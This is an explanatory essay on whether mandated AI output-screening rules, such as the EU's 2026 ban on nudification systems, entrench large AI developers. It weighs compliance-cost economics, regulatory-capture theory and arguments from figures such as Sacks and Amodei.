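# Do mandated output-screening requirements entrench the largest AI developers?

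## What a screening mandate requires and what entrenchment means

Output screening means checking what an AI system produces, before or as the user receives it, and blocking or altering prohibited material. The largest AI companies already do this voluntarily. Since 2023, several governments have imposed screening mandates, which are legal requirements either to screen outputs or to have safeguards that are nearly impossible to provide without screening.

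The dispute over these mandates is partly about competition. Critics argue that a developer with hundreds of millions of users can spread the cost of screening across them while a start-up cannot, so rules meant to restrain the largest firms end up protecting them. Defenders reply that the cost is small, that legislators can exempt small firms, and that the leading laboratories pay it anyway. Judging between these positions requires knowing what a mandate makes a firm do and defining entrenchment strictly enough that evidence could count against the claim.

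### One request through a screened system

Take a photo-editing app. A user uploads a picture of a colleague and types an instruction to change her clothes.

Before the image model runs, a classifier checks the instruction and the photograph. The classifier is a model that sorts content into categories such as allowed and prohibited, and it returns a score for each prohibited category. If a score passes the firm's threshold, the system refuses the request. Otherwise the request goes to the image model, which its developer has trained to refuse certain requests. Refusal training is a safeguard, but it is not output screening because it doesn't involve inspecting the image the model produces.

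If the model does generate a picture, a second classifier, the output screen, checks it, because a harmless-sounding instruction can still produce a nude image. The system then releases the picture, blocks it, or alters it, for instance by blurring part of it. Text is harder to screen because a chatbot's answer reaches the user word by word. The firm must either run the classifier during generation and cut the answer off partway if it fails the check, or make the user wait until the whole answer has been checked.

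The system also logs the request, the scores and the decision. A firm can use these logs to spot users who keep rephrasing a forbidden request and to show a regulator what it did. Staff review borderline cases and a sample of the rest. If the firm offers appeals, a user who thinks the system made a mistake can file one, and a person then has to look at the picture.

How much work this makes for people depends on how rare the prohibited material is. Suppose a service handles a million requests a day, of which 100 would produce prohibited images, and its classifier catches 95 per cent of those while wrongly flagging 0.5 per cent of everything else. The service blocks 95 prohibited images, misses 5, and blocks about 5,000 permitted ones (false positives). Changing the classifier's threshold can reduce misses or false positives only by increasing the other; reducing both requires a better classifier.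 If a law penalises firms for misses but not false positives, they therefore have an incentive to block too much, especially if their classifiers are poor.

Several firms may stand behind the one picture. A developer trained the model. A fine-tuner trained it further, say on fashion photographs. A host runs it on its own machines and sells access, and a deployer built the app on top. At the largest companies a single firm often fills all these roles, which makes screening simple to organise. Where the roles are split, only some of the firms can screen:

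- The host can, because every request and every output passes through its machines.
- The deployer can, for traffic through its own app.
- The developer can only if it also acts as host or deployer. A developer that publishes an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, never receives the requests. It can clean the training data, train in refusals and supply a classifier with the model, but whoever downloads the model can leave the classifier out.
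- The fine-tuner is in the same position, and its further training may weaken the refusals that the developer built in.

When a user runs a downloaded model at home, no firm stands between the model and the picture.

### Duties to screen, duties of result, duties to disclose

Rules about AI output come in three kinds, and treating them as one leads to mistakes in the argument about competition. Some require a firm to screen output. Some require it to achieve a result, such as no prohibited images, by any adequate means. Others require it to test its models or to disclose something, such as a safety plan, an evaluation, or a label on synthetic content. Only the first two kinds count as screening mandates, because a firm can fully meet a testing or disclosure requirement without blocking any output.

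A duty to screen specifies what a firm must build or buy, but the firm has to pay for it even where something cheaper would have worked. Under a duty of result, a small developer could, for example, remove nude images from its training data and so need less filtering later. But the firm doesn't find out whether its measures were adequate until an authority examines them, and a company with a large legal department can handle that uncertainty more easily than a company with none.

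Two groups of laws that often appear in this debate are not screening mandates. The first is several US state laws on frontier developers, the firms that train models at or near the highest level of capability. These laws require plans and reports, and their size thresholds exempt smaller firms. The second is removal rules, which take effect only once an image exists and someone has found it, whereas a screening mandate is supposed to stop the image from reaching anyone. For example, the United States and the United Kingdom now require platforms to take down AI-generated intimate images within 48 hours, according to *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026), a study of deepfakes of European politicians.

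### The EU ban on systems that generate intimate images

The European Union's mandate is among the newest, and it shows how much can depend on one adjective. It originated with Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into the social network X. The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes* credits the ban to a scandal, regulators' anger and a coalition of 57 members of the European Parliament. In late December 2025 xAI gave Grok a new image-editing feature, and within days users were making realistic sexual images of real women and girls. The Next Web reported an estimate by AI Forensics, a Paris non-profit, that the tool produced at least 6,700 sexual images on 5 and 6 January 2026 alone. xAI was a large developer with ample means to screen Grok's output.

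Until then, Euronews (2026) explained, the EU had treated deepfakes mainly as a problem of content, privacy and transparency, and no single law specifically prohibited "nudification", the use of AI to undress people in photographs. The new ban became part of the Digital Omnibus on AI, even though that package was meant to lighten the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission's proposal of November 2025 contained no such ban. The Council, which represents the member states, and the Parliament each added one in March 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. Any costing the Commission did for its own proposal therefore left out the ban.

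Negotiators then reached a deal on 7 May, which the Khaleej Times' *European Union strikes deal to ban sexualised AI deepfakes* (2026), an AFP report, placed in the context of global outrage over Grok. The European Parliament's *AI Act* press release records that Parliament approved the text by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps and AI systems* dates that vote to 16 June, the Council's adoption to 29 June and the start of the ban to 2 December 2026, eleven months after the scandal.

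The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) adds two items to the list of prohibited practices in Article 5 of the AI Act. One covers systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without the person's explicit consent. The other covers child sexual abuse material.

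A provider breaks the ban if its system is intended for making such material. For other systems, including general-purpose products, an authority has to establish that the system's design, training or functions make the material "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", that a user can obtain it without significant technical modification, and that the system lacks "reasonable and adequate technical safety measures and other safeguards". Those safeguards must reliably prevent the material, taking foreseeable misuse into account, and must correct misuse that the provider observes or others report. For example, a photo editor that undresses people whenever a user rephrases the request breaks the ban unless the provider has put adequate safeguards in place.

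In the Act, a "deployer" is someone who uses a system in the course of their work, and the ban applies to deployers only if they use the system for the purpose of making the prohibited material. A company that builds an app on another firm's model and sells it under its own name might ordinarily be called a deployer, but the Act treats it as the provider of that app. However small the company is, it carries the full duty, even if it had no part in training the model.

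Recital 12 explains which measures count as adequate. (Recitals are the numbered explanations at the head of an EU law; courts use them to interpret the articles, but they impose no duties.) It lists several options, none of them compulsory: data cleaning, refusal training, safe prompt design and output controls, guardrails on prompts, content classification and filtering, usage restrictions, abuse detection, and procedures for acting on notices. Measures should be reasonable for the specific system, and they are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood, even when users try to get round them. If someone does get round them, the provider must take corrective steps, which may take account of how it released the system, including whether the release was open-source.

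So the ban is a duty of result, and in principle a provider could satisfy it without an output classifier. In practice that looks hard for anyone who runs an image generator as an online service. Users find ways past refusal training, and providers should plan for that under the recital. Checking the finished image is the obvious second safeguard. The benchmark also changes over time, and if "state of the art" comes to mean whatever the best-funded laboratories do, each improvement they make raises the standard for everyone else. The European Union's text ties reasonableness to the system and does not mention the provider's resources.

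No classifier can tell from a picture alone whether the person in it consented. Under the recital, a system intended for intimate images of real people should collect and demonstrate consent. The recital also excludes several things from the ban, including cartoonish depictions, nudes of unidentifiable people, partial nudity that reveals no intimate parts, and edits that change only the background of an existing intimate picture. A provider that cannot reliably make these distinctions will probably block all realistic nudity, including lawful uses.

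The ban applies to firms of every size, with no exemption or lighter duty for those below a given level of revenue, users, staff or training compute. Size does affect the maximum fine, which is €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized enterprises. The 2026 amendments extended the lower cap to "small mid-caps", firms that have just outgrown the small-business definition, for other infringements but not for breaches of this ban, as Jarovsky (2026) points out in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*.

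Firms that are too big for the small-business rule but have a turnover under €500 million face a higher maximum fine, as a share of turnover, than the largest firms do. A small company with a turnover of €40 million risks at most €2.8 million, or 7 per cent, and a company with €100 billion risks at most €7 billion, also 7 per cent. A small mid-cap with €100 million risks up to €35 million, more than a third of a year's sales. These are maximums, and under the Act member states must consider the economic viability of small firms and small mid-caps when they set penalties. Even so, a company growing into a serious rival passes through the range where the maximum is proportionally higher.

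Enforcement arrangements are still incomplete. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*, a press release of 2 December 2026, announced draft guidelines open for comment until 8 January 2027, so providers must already comply with the ban before the official guidance is final. On the same day, the Commission sent questions about nudification apps to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta under a separate law on platforms. The EU's AI Office supervises systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, as well as those inside the very largest platforms. National authorities generally supervise apps built on another company's model. In November, 81 members of the European Parliament warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia lacked a proper framework to enforce the ban, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools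 takes effect* (2026).

The ban has no size threshold, and an exemption for small providers would have spared many of the businesses it exists to close. Shultz and colleagues searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found 50 of them, including 46 women, depicted in or associated with deepfake pornography. They write that most of the harm occurs on small and often offshore sites, while the EU's strongest existing duties bind only the largest platforms. The ban applies to foreign providers who serve people in the EU, but an authority has to find them to enforce it, and it may not be able to find whoever runs an anonymous site abroad.

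### Other mandates in force

Four other jurisdictions had rules in force in December 2026 that meet the definition at least in part.

- China has since 2023 held providers of public generative AI services responsible for what those services produce, and a national standard sets out how to test and filter it.
- California's companion-chatbot law, in force since 1 January 2026, requires operators to maintain a protocol for preventing output that encourages or dwells on suicide and self-harm, and to take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images where they know the user is a minor.
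- India's amended rules on synthetic media, in force since 20 February 2026, require services that let users create such media to deploy technical measures against unlawful material, including child abuse images and non-consensual intimate images, and to label the rest.
- The United Kingdom's Online Safety Act 2023 covers chatbots that search the web or let users share generated content with one another, whose providers must take proportionate steps against illegal content; in February 2026 the government announced that it would extend those duties to other chatbots.

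China's screening rules are the broadest of these because they cover political speech, while the others cover narrow categories of material. This affects cost, since a firm can buy or borrow a classifier for nudity far more easily than one for everything a government might object to.

### What a mandate costs, and when it entrenches

A fixed cost does not depend on how many customers or requests a firm serves. Building a classifier, writing the policy behind it and paying a lawyer to read Recital 12 are fixed costs. A running cost rises with each request: the computing time for the check, and the reviewer's minutes when someone appeals. If F is the fixed cost per year, v the running cost per request and q the number of requests, screening costs the firm, on average,

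F/q + v per request.

Suppose the fixed annual cost F is €2 million and the cost per request v is 0.05 cents. A firm that serves a billion requests a year pays 0.25 cents for each. A firm that serves ten million pays just over 20 cents, about 80 times as much, for the same protection. These figures are invented, but the critics' economic case rests entirely on the fact that a smaller firm spreads F over fewer requests. The gap closes if F is small, or if the firm can rent screening by the request and so replace the fixed cost with a per-request one.

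Entry cost is everything a firm must spend before it can sell anything. A screening mandate adds the cost of whatever parts of the screening system must be in place at launch. This spending is riskier than later spending because the firm makes it before knowing whether anyone wants the product.

Entrenchment is a lasting gain in the position of the largest firms that occurs because rivals leave, stay small or never enter. A bad year for small firms doesn't count if new ones replace them, and neither does growth that the leaders owe to better models. A mandate causes entrenchment only if the rule itself keeps rivals out or holds them back.

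Economists usually measure the position of large firms with a concentration index called the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squared percentage market shares of all firms in a market. It ranges from near zero, for a market of many tiny firms, to 10,000 for a monopoly. If a market for AI image editors has five firms and the smallest, E, closes because of a screening mandate, the effect on the index depends on where E's customers go.

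| Firm | Share before (%) | E's customers spread in proportion | All go to A | All go to D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 42.1 | 45 | 40 |
| B | 25 | 26.3 | 25 | 25 |
| C | 20 | 21.1 | 20 | 20 |
| D | 10 | 10.5 | 10 | 15 |
| E | 5 | – | – | – |
| Index | 2,750 | 3,019 | 3,150 | 2,850 |

The first figure is 40² + 25² + 20² + 10² + 5² = 2,750. The index rises by 100 to 400 points in every case. The 2023 US merger guidelines treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated and presume that a merger adding more than 100 points there is harmful. Yet in the last column, the index rises even though the largest firm has gained nothing and its nearest small rival has grown by half.

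A higher index also does not necessarily mean higher prices, because it is calculated only from market shares. If the four remaining firms can serve E's customers at little extra cost, and customers can switch in an afternoon, a firm that raises its price will lose customers to the other three. The index would rise even if E had charged more than its rivals for a worse product, or if E were a nudification app that legislators wanted to close.

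Whether any harm lasts depends on whether new firms enter. If a new firm F opens the following year and takes 5 per cent of the market from the others in proportion, the index in the second column falls back to 2,750. If the mandate has raised the entry cost so far that nobody tries, it stays at 3,019. The index can also understate harm. Suppose E survives, but three start-ups that would have challenged A give up because of what the classifier would cost. The five market shares don't change, so the index stays at 2,750, although competition has suffered more than it would have from E's closure. A study of entrenchment therefore needs to estimate how many firms would have entered without the rule, as well as count those that left.

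## The case that mandates protect the largest developers

Critics of screening mandates expect them to deter mostly small firms from entering the market, and the largest developers to keep the customers those firms would have won. Most steps in their argument do not depend on large firms asking for the law.

### From compliance cost to protected market

A ten-person start-up might want to compete with one of the largest developers by selling an image editor to advertising agencies. Under a duty like the EU's, it would need safeguards, tests showing that they work, a complaints procedure and legal advice on all of it. Critics believe most of these costs are fixed, and large relative to a start-up's budget. Perault and Ramaswamy (2025), in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, a post for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, write that a large company may have thousands of lawyers,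 while a start-up often has no general counsel.

Perault and Ramaswamy add that a large developer, besides spreading compliance costs over more sales, can use revenue from other products to keep its AI prices steady. A start-up must either absorb the costs or raise its price and risk losing business.

Customers may then widen the gap. An agency that resells the editor under its own name counts as a provider under the EU's AI Act, so it has good reason to choose a supplier whose safeguards it can point to. A large developer can show years of test records, more than an equally careful start-up has. The record of data protection law can help settle whether buyers behave this way. If they do, start-ups could lose those customers for a long time, because a business that has built one supplier's model into its workflows and prompt libraries finds it costly to switch (Burnat and Davidson, *Scaling,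 Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, 2026).

Mandates can also deter investors. Suppose, with invented figures, that the start-up needs €10 million and has a one in five chance of being worth €60 million. Its expected value is €12 million, so it is worth backing. If there is also a one in five chance that an authority will find the safeguards inadequate and order a successful product off the market, the expected value falls to €9.6 million. The investor then declines, even though the start-up has spent nothing on compliance. Perault and Ramaswamy consider compliance costs a smaller threat to small developers than the risk of being unable to release a model at all.

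Finally, the largest developers are well placed to influence how "adequate" screening is defined, because they employ many of the people who know most about it and can spare staff to sit on committees. Burnat and Davidson cite research finding that the EU's Act relies on standards bodies that AI vendors influence. Firms that have elaborate screening systems are likely to draft standards that describe similar systems.

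Only this last step involves influence over the rules. The others would follow even if legislators wrote the law with no help from industry. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) relates the economist Sam Peltzman's argument that rules with some health or safety benefit can still weaken competition. Established drug companies cope with the cost of proving a medicine safe and effective far better than small innovators, and the US banking reforms of 2010 led many smaller banks to leave the market.

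### Why an industry might want a costly rule

The theory behind the charge of capture dates to Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), which argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and serves mainly its interests. Stigler began by asking why the US oil industry sought a quota on imported oil instead of a cash subsidy. The quota cost Americans at least $5 billion a year in higher prices, yet the industry would have found $2.5 billion in cash equally attractive. Stigler's answer was that existing refiners would have had to share a subsidy with every new refiner it attracted, so an industry with political power prefers control over entry. Stigler noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board had not let a single new trunk airline start since 1938.

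Industries also want the state to restrict substitutes for their products. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the railway. Across 48 states, Stigler found looser weight limits for four-wheel trucks where farmers owned more trucks, where trucks threatened railways less and where roads were better. Together these factors explained about half the variation in the limits. The result supports Stigler's theory, but a legislator concerned only with the public interest would also consider road quality.

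The theory predicts that established developers would prefer a screening mandate to a subsidy for safety work, and would most like a mandate that firms must satisfy before launch. Developers that sell access to their models would also want the mandate to cover downloadable models, the substitute they cannot control. But Stigler thought politics gives small firms more influence than their market share would. Under the original oil quotas, the smallest refiners could import 11.4 per cent of the oil they processed and the largest only 3.8 per cent. By that logic, screening laws would be expected to contain generous concessions to small developers, but the EU ban offers them little beyond lower maximum fines.

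Later scholars have been more cautious than Stigler. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that Stigler's article never used the phrase "regulatory capture". A fiftieth-anniversary essay in ProMarket lists his claim about regulation "as a rule" first among the article's weaknesses because it goes too far.

In *Raising Rivals' Costs*, Salop and Scheffman (1983) explained how a single dominant firm could profit from a rule that it also has to obey. Raising rivals' costs is cheaper than trying to ruin them by selling below cost, which loses money on every sale. Their examples include a mandatory product standard that excludes rivals at almost no cost to the dominant firm. The dominant firm can benefit even if its rivals stay in business, because higher costs make them sell less, so it can immediately raise its price or take their customers.

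Their model has one dominant firm and many small ones that follow its price. Suppose a mandate raises the small firms' marginal cost, the cost of serving one more request, by m. If the dominant firm keeps its output constant, the market price rises by

m / (1 + e / ((1 − s) × k)),

where s is the dominant firm's market share, e is the percentage by which customers cut their purchases when the price rises by 1 per cent, and k is the percentage by which the small firms increase their output in response to the same rise. The dominant firm gains if the price goes up by more than its own average cost.

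Suppose the mandate costs small firms 0.4 cents per request and the leader 0.05 cents, the leader has 60 per cent of the market, and k is 2. If e is 1, the price rises by about 0.18 cents and the leader gains. If e is 6, because customers would readily do without the service, the price rises by just under 0.05 cents and the leader gains nothing. So a dominant developer has most to gain from a mandate where customers have no good alternative to AI.

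The formula also exposes a gap in the usual argument about AI, which is mainly about fixed costs. A fixed cost doesn't change how many requests an existing firm wants to serve, since the firm owes the money either way. It affects the market only by making a firm close or keeping one from opening. Hviid and Olczak, in *Raising rivals fixed costs*, note that the traditional theory dealt with variable costs. Salop, Scheffman and Schwartz (1984), in *A Bidding Analysis of Special Interest Regulation*, point out that a potential entrant looks at its average cost, which includes the fixed part. Critics who rely on fixed costs therefore have to show that firms closed or never started, not just that compliance bills rose.

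Paying for screening by the request would avoid much of that fixed cost, but it adds a marginal cost, which affects the prices developers charge. If the largest developer also sells the screening service, it sets one of its competitors' costs. Salop and Scheffman discuss a similar case, in which a dominant firm controls an input that its rivals need and charges them more for it.

In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), Yandle, then executive director of the US Federal Trade Commission, offered an explanation of how a law like this could win public support. Baptists campaign for laws that close bars on Sundays because they disapprove of drinking, and bootleggers support the same laws because the bars are their competition. In an earlier government job reviewing proposed regulations, Yandle had met industry representatives who feared that economists might get rid of costly rules. He also argued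 that regulators like simple, uniform rules because they are easier to enforce, leave fewer decisions to get wrong and look fair.

This suggests that screening mandates would begin with a widely shared moral concern, apply equally to every firm and have quiet support from companies that already comply. The EU ban has the first two features. Bootleggers, the companies quietly supporting the ban, are harder to find, since the scandal behind it concerned xAI, itself a large developer. The lack of a size threshold can also be explained without bootleggers, because many nudification sites are small.

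In Yandle's account, an advantage created by a rule can last because those who gain from the rule defend it, which makes reform difficult. New technology can still make the protection worthless, as microwave and satellite links did for the American telephone monopoly. A barrier based on the cost of today's classifiers could likewise stop protecting the largest developers if good classifiers became cheap.

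### What the critics of AI laws oppose

The best-known versions of the argument about AI target laws that mostly don't require screening. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, made the argument against California's A.B. 412, a bill on training data. EFF first described the bill as requiring every developer, including hobbyists, to identify the registered copyrighted works used to train a model, although the copyright register is not machine-readable. EFF later wrote that amendments had made compliance even harder. Developers would have to help rights holders create digital "fingerprints" of their works, for which no standard exists, and could face penalties of up to $1,000 a day per violation. A two-person start-up would face the same requirements as Google or Meta. EFF predicts that small developers would "shut down, sell out, or never enter the field".

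That is a forecast by a campaigning organisation, and neither post estimates what compliance would cost. The analogy with screening is also partial. A.B. 412 requires disclosure, and much of EFF's complaint is that nobody could fully comply with it, whereas firms already run classifiers for nudity. Like A.B. 412, though, a screening mandate would impose the same duty on firms of every size, with no settled standard for meeting it.

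Andreessen Horowitz speaks for what it calls "Little Tech", meaning start-ups and open-source developers. Perault and Ramaswamy mainly criticize California's A.B. 1018 and Colorado's S.B. 205, which concern discrimination by automated systems, and New York's RAISE Act, which concerns catastrophic risks. They object to the safety protocols, impact assessments, audits and disclosures in these measures, and complain that such procedures do little to stop harmful uses of AI. The RAISE Act does call for "appropriate safeguards", so it comes closer to requiring results than they suggest. A screening mandate is less open to their complaint, because its whole purpose is to block harmful output. They count a New York proposal to impose liability for chatbots that impersonate licensed professionals among the state measures that raise no problem under the constitution's commerce clause. A firm facing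 that liability would probably have to screen what its chatbot produces.

The only measured effect on competition that Andreessen Horowitz cites comes from a study of Europe's privacy law. The firm also has a stake in the outcome. It manages funds that own parts of AI companies, and it led early investment rounds in Character.AI, a companion-chatbot service, and Black Forest Labs, which makes image generators. California's chatbot law and the EU ban cover these kinds of products. The firm's interest is a reason to check its cost claims against other evidence, but it also lets the firm see how start-ups and their backers make decisions.

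David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, argues most directly that mandates protect the largest developers. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, called for mandatory risk assessments, independent audits, evaluators inside the laboratories and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model may help to develop the next. Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture" (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). He wrote that big labs can absorb these "fixed costs", especially when they sell a single model family, but that the plan would not work for the many small custom models that businesses now use.

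The burden of compliance can depend on how many models a firm builds, as well as on the sales over which it can spread the costs. If the law requires an assessment of each model, a laboratory with one model family pays once, while a firm that builds fifty custom models for fifty clients may pay fifty times. Output screening would probably burden that firm less. A classifier runs outside the model, so the firm could use the same one for all fifty, although it would still have to test it with each model.

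Sacks is open to some duties on large developers. In an October post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), Sacks wrote that some ideas in a draft bill, which Sacks attributed to Anthropic, "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies". Sacks objected to the size threshold of 10²⁵ training operations, which Sacks expected most of Silicon Valley to cross eventually. Constantin's *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (2026) reports that in September Sacks had said product liability, rather than an approval regime, should discipline AI developers. Liability would spare a start-up the paperwork before launch but leave it unsure how much safety is enough, and EFF opposes A.B. 412 partly because it fears that lawsuits would keep new firms out.

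Some people who worry about capture want more regulation. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should police itself, and points out that Amodei's company is winning the race he proposes to slow. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, criticises Trump for saying that no regulation is needed, but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. Independent drafting would reduce the incumbents' influence over standards but wouldn't change the fixed cost.

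### What lobbying can and cannot show

Sacks treats a large laboratory's support for a rule as a sign that the rule serves it. Executives have sometimes said themselves that rules can favor large companies. In a June 2026 column in Reason, a libertarian magazine, Nick Gillespie recalls Mark Zuckerberg's 2018 remark that a company as large as Facebook has the resources to follow more rules, while a smaller company just getting started might find it harder. Zuckerberg was talking about rules for online platforms in general, but critics of output-screening mandates use the same reasoning.

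But a developer may support a rule for other reasons. It may fear the harm that the rule addresses, prefer one national law to fifty state laws, or already pay for safeguards and want its competitors to pay too. Salop, Scheffman and Schwartz proposed a partial test. If a rule could not plausibly raise rivals' costs and bring its supporters monopoly profits, the pursuit of those profits does not explain it. A rule that could do both may still be good, since it can benefit consumers while enriching some producers. They also wrote in 1984 that there was little conclusive evidence that profit-seeking alone explained laws of this kind.

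Amodei's audits and assessments could raise rivals' costs, as Sacks says, but the waiting period would most burden whichever laboratory has the strongest new model ready to use. VandeHei and Allen report that Anthropic had already delayed the training of its next model by six weeks. But even a rule that burdens the leaders can be profitable for them. In Salop, Scheffman and Schwartz's model, regulation can take the place of an agreement among producers to restrict output, and the whole industry may profit from the higher price. The test therefore can't rule out self-interest in Amodei's plan. The plan also contains no output-screening duty, so Anthropic's support for it is poor evidence about who would gain from one.

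Large developers have also fought AI laws. In 2024 California's legislature passed S.B. 1047, which would have required safeguards against catastrophic harm from models that cost more than $100 million to train. OpenAI opposed the bill in a letter to its author, Senator Scott Wiener. Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz also objected, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. This opposition is consistent with Stigler's theory, because a law that binds only the largest firms gives them no advantage over small ones.

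A 2025 California bill, A.B. 1064, came closer to requiring output screening. It would have barred companies from offering companion chatbots to children if the chatbots could foreseeably encourage self-harm or engage in sexually explicit exchanges. The bill required a result that would have been hard to achieve without checking output. TechNet, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, opposed the bill. Newsom vetoed it and signed the milder companion-chatbot law that is now in force.

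So large firms do not automatically welcome such duties, and if their support for some laws counts as evidence of capture, their opposition to others should count as evidence against it. But a company can sincerely fight a law that ends up protecting it. The start-up with the image editor would face the same compliance costs, cautious customers and hesitant investors whichever side Google had taken.

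## The case that mandates need not favour large firms

Defenders of screening mandates make two independent arguments that mandates need not entrench large firms. The first is that voluntary screening puts careful firms at a disadvantage, so a legal duty makes competition fairer. The second is that computing power, capital, data and distribution decide who can compete in AI, and that screening costs are minor by comparison.

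### When only careful firms pay

Amodei makes the fairness argument in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. Since mid-2025 Anthropic has run classifiers that block output useful for making biological weapons. Amodei writes that they make up close to 5 per cent of the cost of running some models, and that companies are not required to keep such classifiers. He fears a "prisoner's dilemma" in which companies remove them to cut costs.

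In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both are worse off if they both defect than if neither does. In an invented example, two equal AI firms each earn €40 million a year before paying €3 million for screening. A firm that drops screening alone can lower its prices and take €2 million of profit from the other. Each firm that drops screening also makes a scandal more likely, and the risk of losing public trust lowers both firms' expected profits by €2.5 million each.

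| Annual profit, € million | B screens | B drops screening |
|---|---|---|
| A screens | A 37, B 37 | A 32.5, B 39.5 |
| A drops screening | A 39.5, B 32.5 | A 35, B 35 |

A earns €2.5 million more by dropping its classifiers, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both drop them and earn €35 million instead of €37 million. A one in four chance of a €12 million fine would outweigh the €2.5 million gain, so both would keep screening and earn €37 million.

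Amodei also calls this a problem of negative externalities, or harm to people outside the market, but that is a different situation. If victims bore all the harm from the scandal, two firms that dropped screening would earn €40 million each. Neither would want a mandate, and a voluntary agreement to screen would probably collapse. Supporting a mandate therefore makes more sense for a company that expects to suffer from its rivals' scandals.

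Voluntary commitments give a careful firm little assurance about its competitors. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examined the commitments in twelve companies' published plans for managing catastrophic risks, but a company can usually change a plan it wrote itself. Even Karpf, who doubts that the industry should police itself, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom.

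But Amodei also writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that recruits often choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that competitors become interested in the practice once a few recruits tell them that was the reason. He thinks customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect. However, people can reward only practices they notice, and few customers would know if a company had weakened a classifier.

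The Grok scandal shows how a mandate could restrain a large firm. If services that blocked sexual images of real people lost users to Grok as a result, a mandate would have protected those services from a large competitor.

### What Amodei proposes

Amodei has not proposed a general duty to screen. In January 2026 he wanted legislation to begin with transparency, though he thought the time for a targeted law on biological weapons might be near. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published that June, he considered the risks clear enough for binding rules modelled on aviation safety. A qualified third party would test every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power, in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that posed unacceptable risks. Developers would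 also have to protect their models from theft and report serious incidents.

Such a law might still require screening in practice if testers examine the service as customers will use it, because a classifier cannot help a developer pass a test of the bare model. A developer whose model can give out too much information about pathogens could pass a test of the service by adding a classifier, and might have no other quick remedy. In that case, the law would work like a duty of result for the most capable models.

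Amodei's caution about detailed rules comes partly from Anthropic's experience with its own rules. He writes that under a rigid list of safety requirements, the ones that matter very little can easily take up 95 per cent of the compliance effort. A small firm would be even less able than Anthropic to absorb that wasted effort.

The compute threshold is supposed to protect smaller developers. In a post of August 2026, Amodei wrote that Anthropic tries to design proposals that slow down frontier companies and help their smaller competitors, for example through stricter tests for the best models than for those catching up. He also pointed to California's S.B. 53, a transparency law that he said completely exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue. (It does require some reports from smaller developers of frontier models.)

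### The same duty at different prices

Critics reply that the same rule can cost firms very different amounts. The two firms in the table are equally large and pay only a running cost. Under a mandate, a start-up with a hundredth of their customers that has never screened anything would also have to pay the fixed cost of a screening system. A large firm that already screens gains when its careless large rival has to start paying, and gains again, in the way Salop and Scheffman described, when the start-up's costs rise.

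So the fairness argument depends on which firms were avoiding the cost of screening. If they were mostly large, a mandate can make competition fairer without hurting many entrants, but if they were mostly small, it can entrench the leaders even as it removes an unfair advantage.

Critics also doubt that thresholds will spare the firms they are meant to spare. Frazier (2026) writes in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults* that start-ups dispute that revenue limits free them from higher compliance burdens. The cutoff Sacks objects to is about one-hundredth of the computing power associated with leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Anthropic Armageddon* argues that only wealthy companies could afford the independent testing Amodei wants.

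That last objection is weak if the threshold is high. Training a model with 10²⁶ operations cost roughly $100 million in 2023, so any firm that did it was well funded. But at the same prices, 10²⁵ operations would have cost about $10 million, and the cost of reaching any fixed threshold falls as chips improve.

A leading laboratory could also shape a law in its favour by limiting its own duties. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that safety advocates objected to Anthropic's draft bill because they thought it would make a dangerous model harder to stop. The company said it would revise the bill.

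Product liability, which Sacks prefers, could also make careless firms pay, without requiring anyone to install a classifier. Constantin notes that strict European liability rules start on 9 December 2026. But liability deters poorly when the damage could far exceed a company's assets, as in a biological attack, or when a victim cannot find out which service made an image.

### If AI does the compliance work

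All of this depends on compliance staying expensive for small firms. In *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, a working paper from the Institute for Law & AI, O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) argue that AI will make much of it cheap. The two generally place themselves on opposite sides of the debate over regulating AI, and Frazier also wrote the reply to Amodei about revenue limits.

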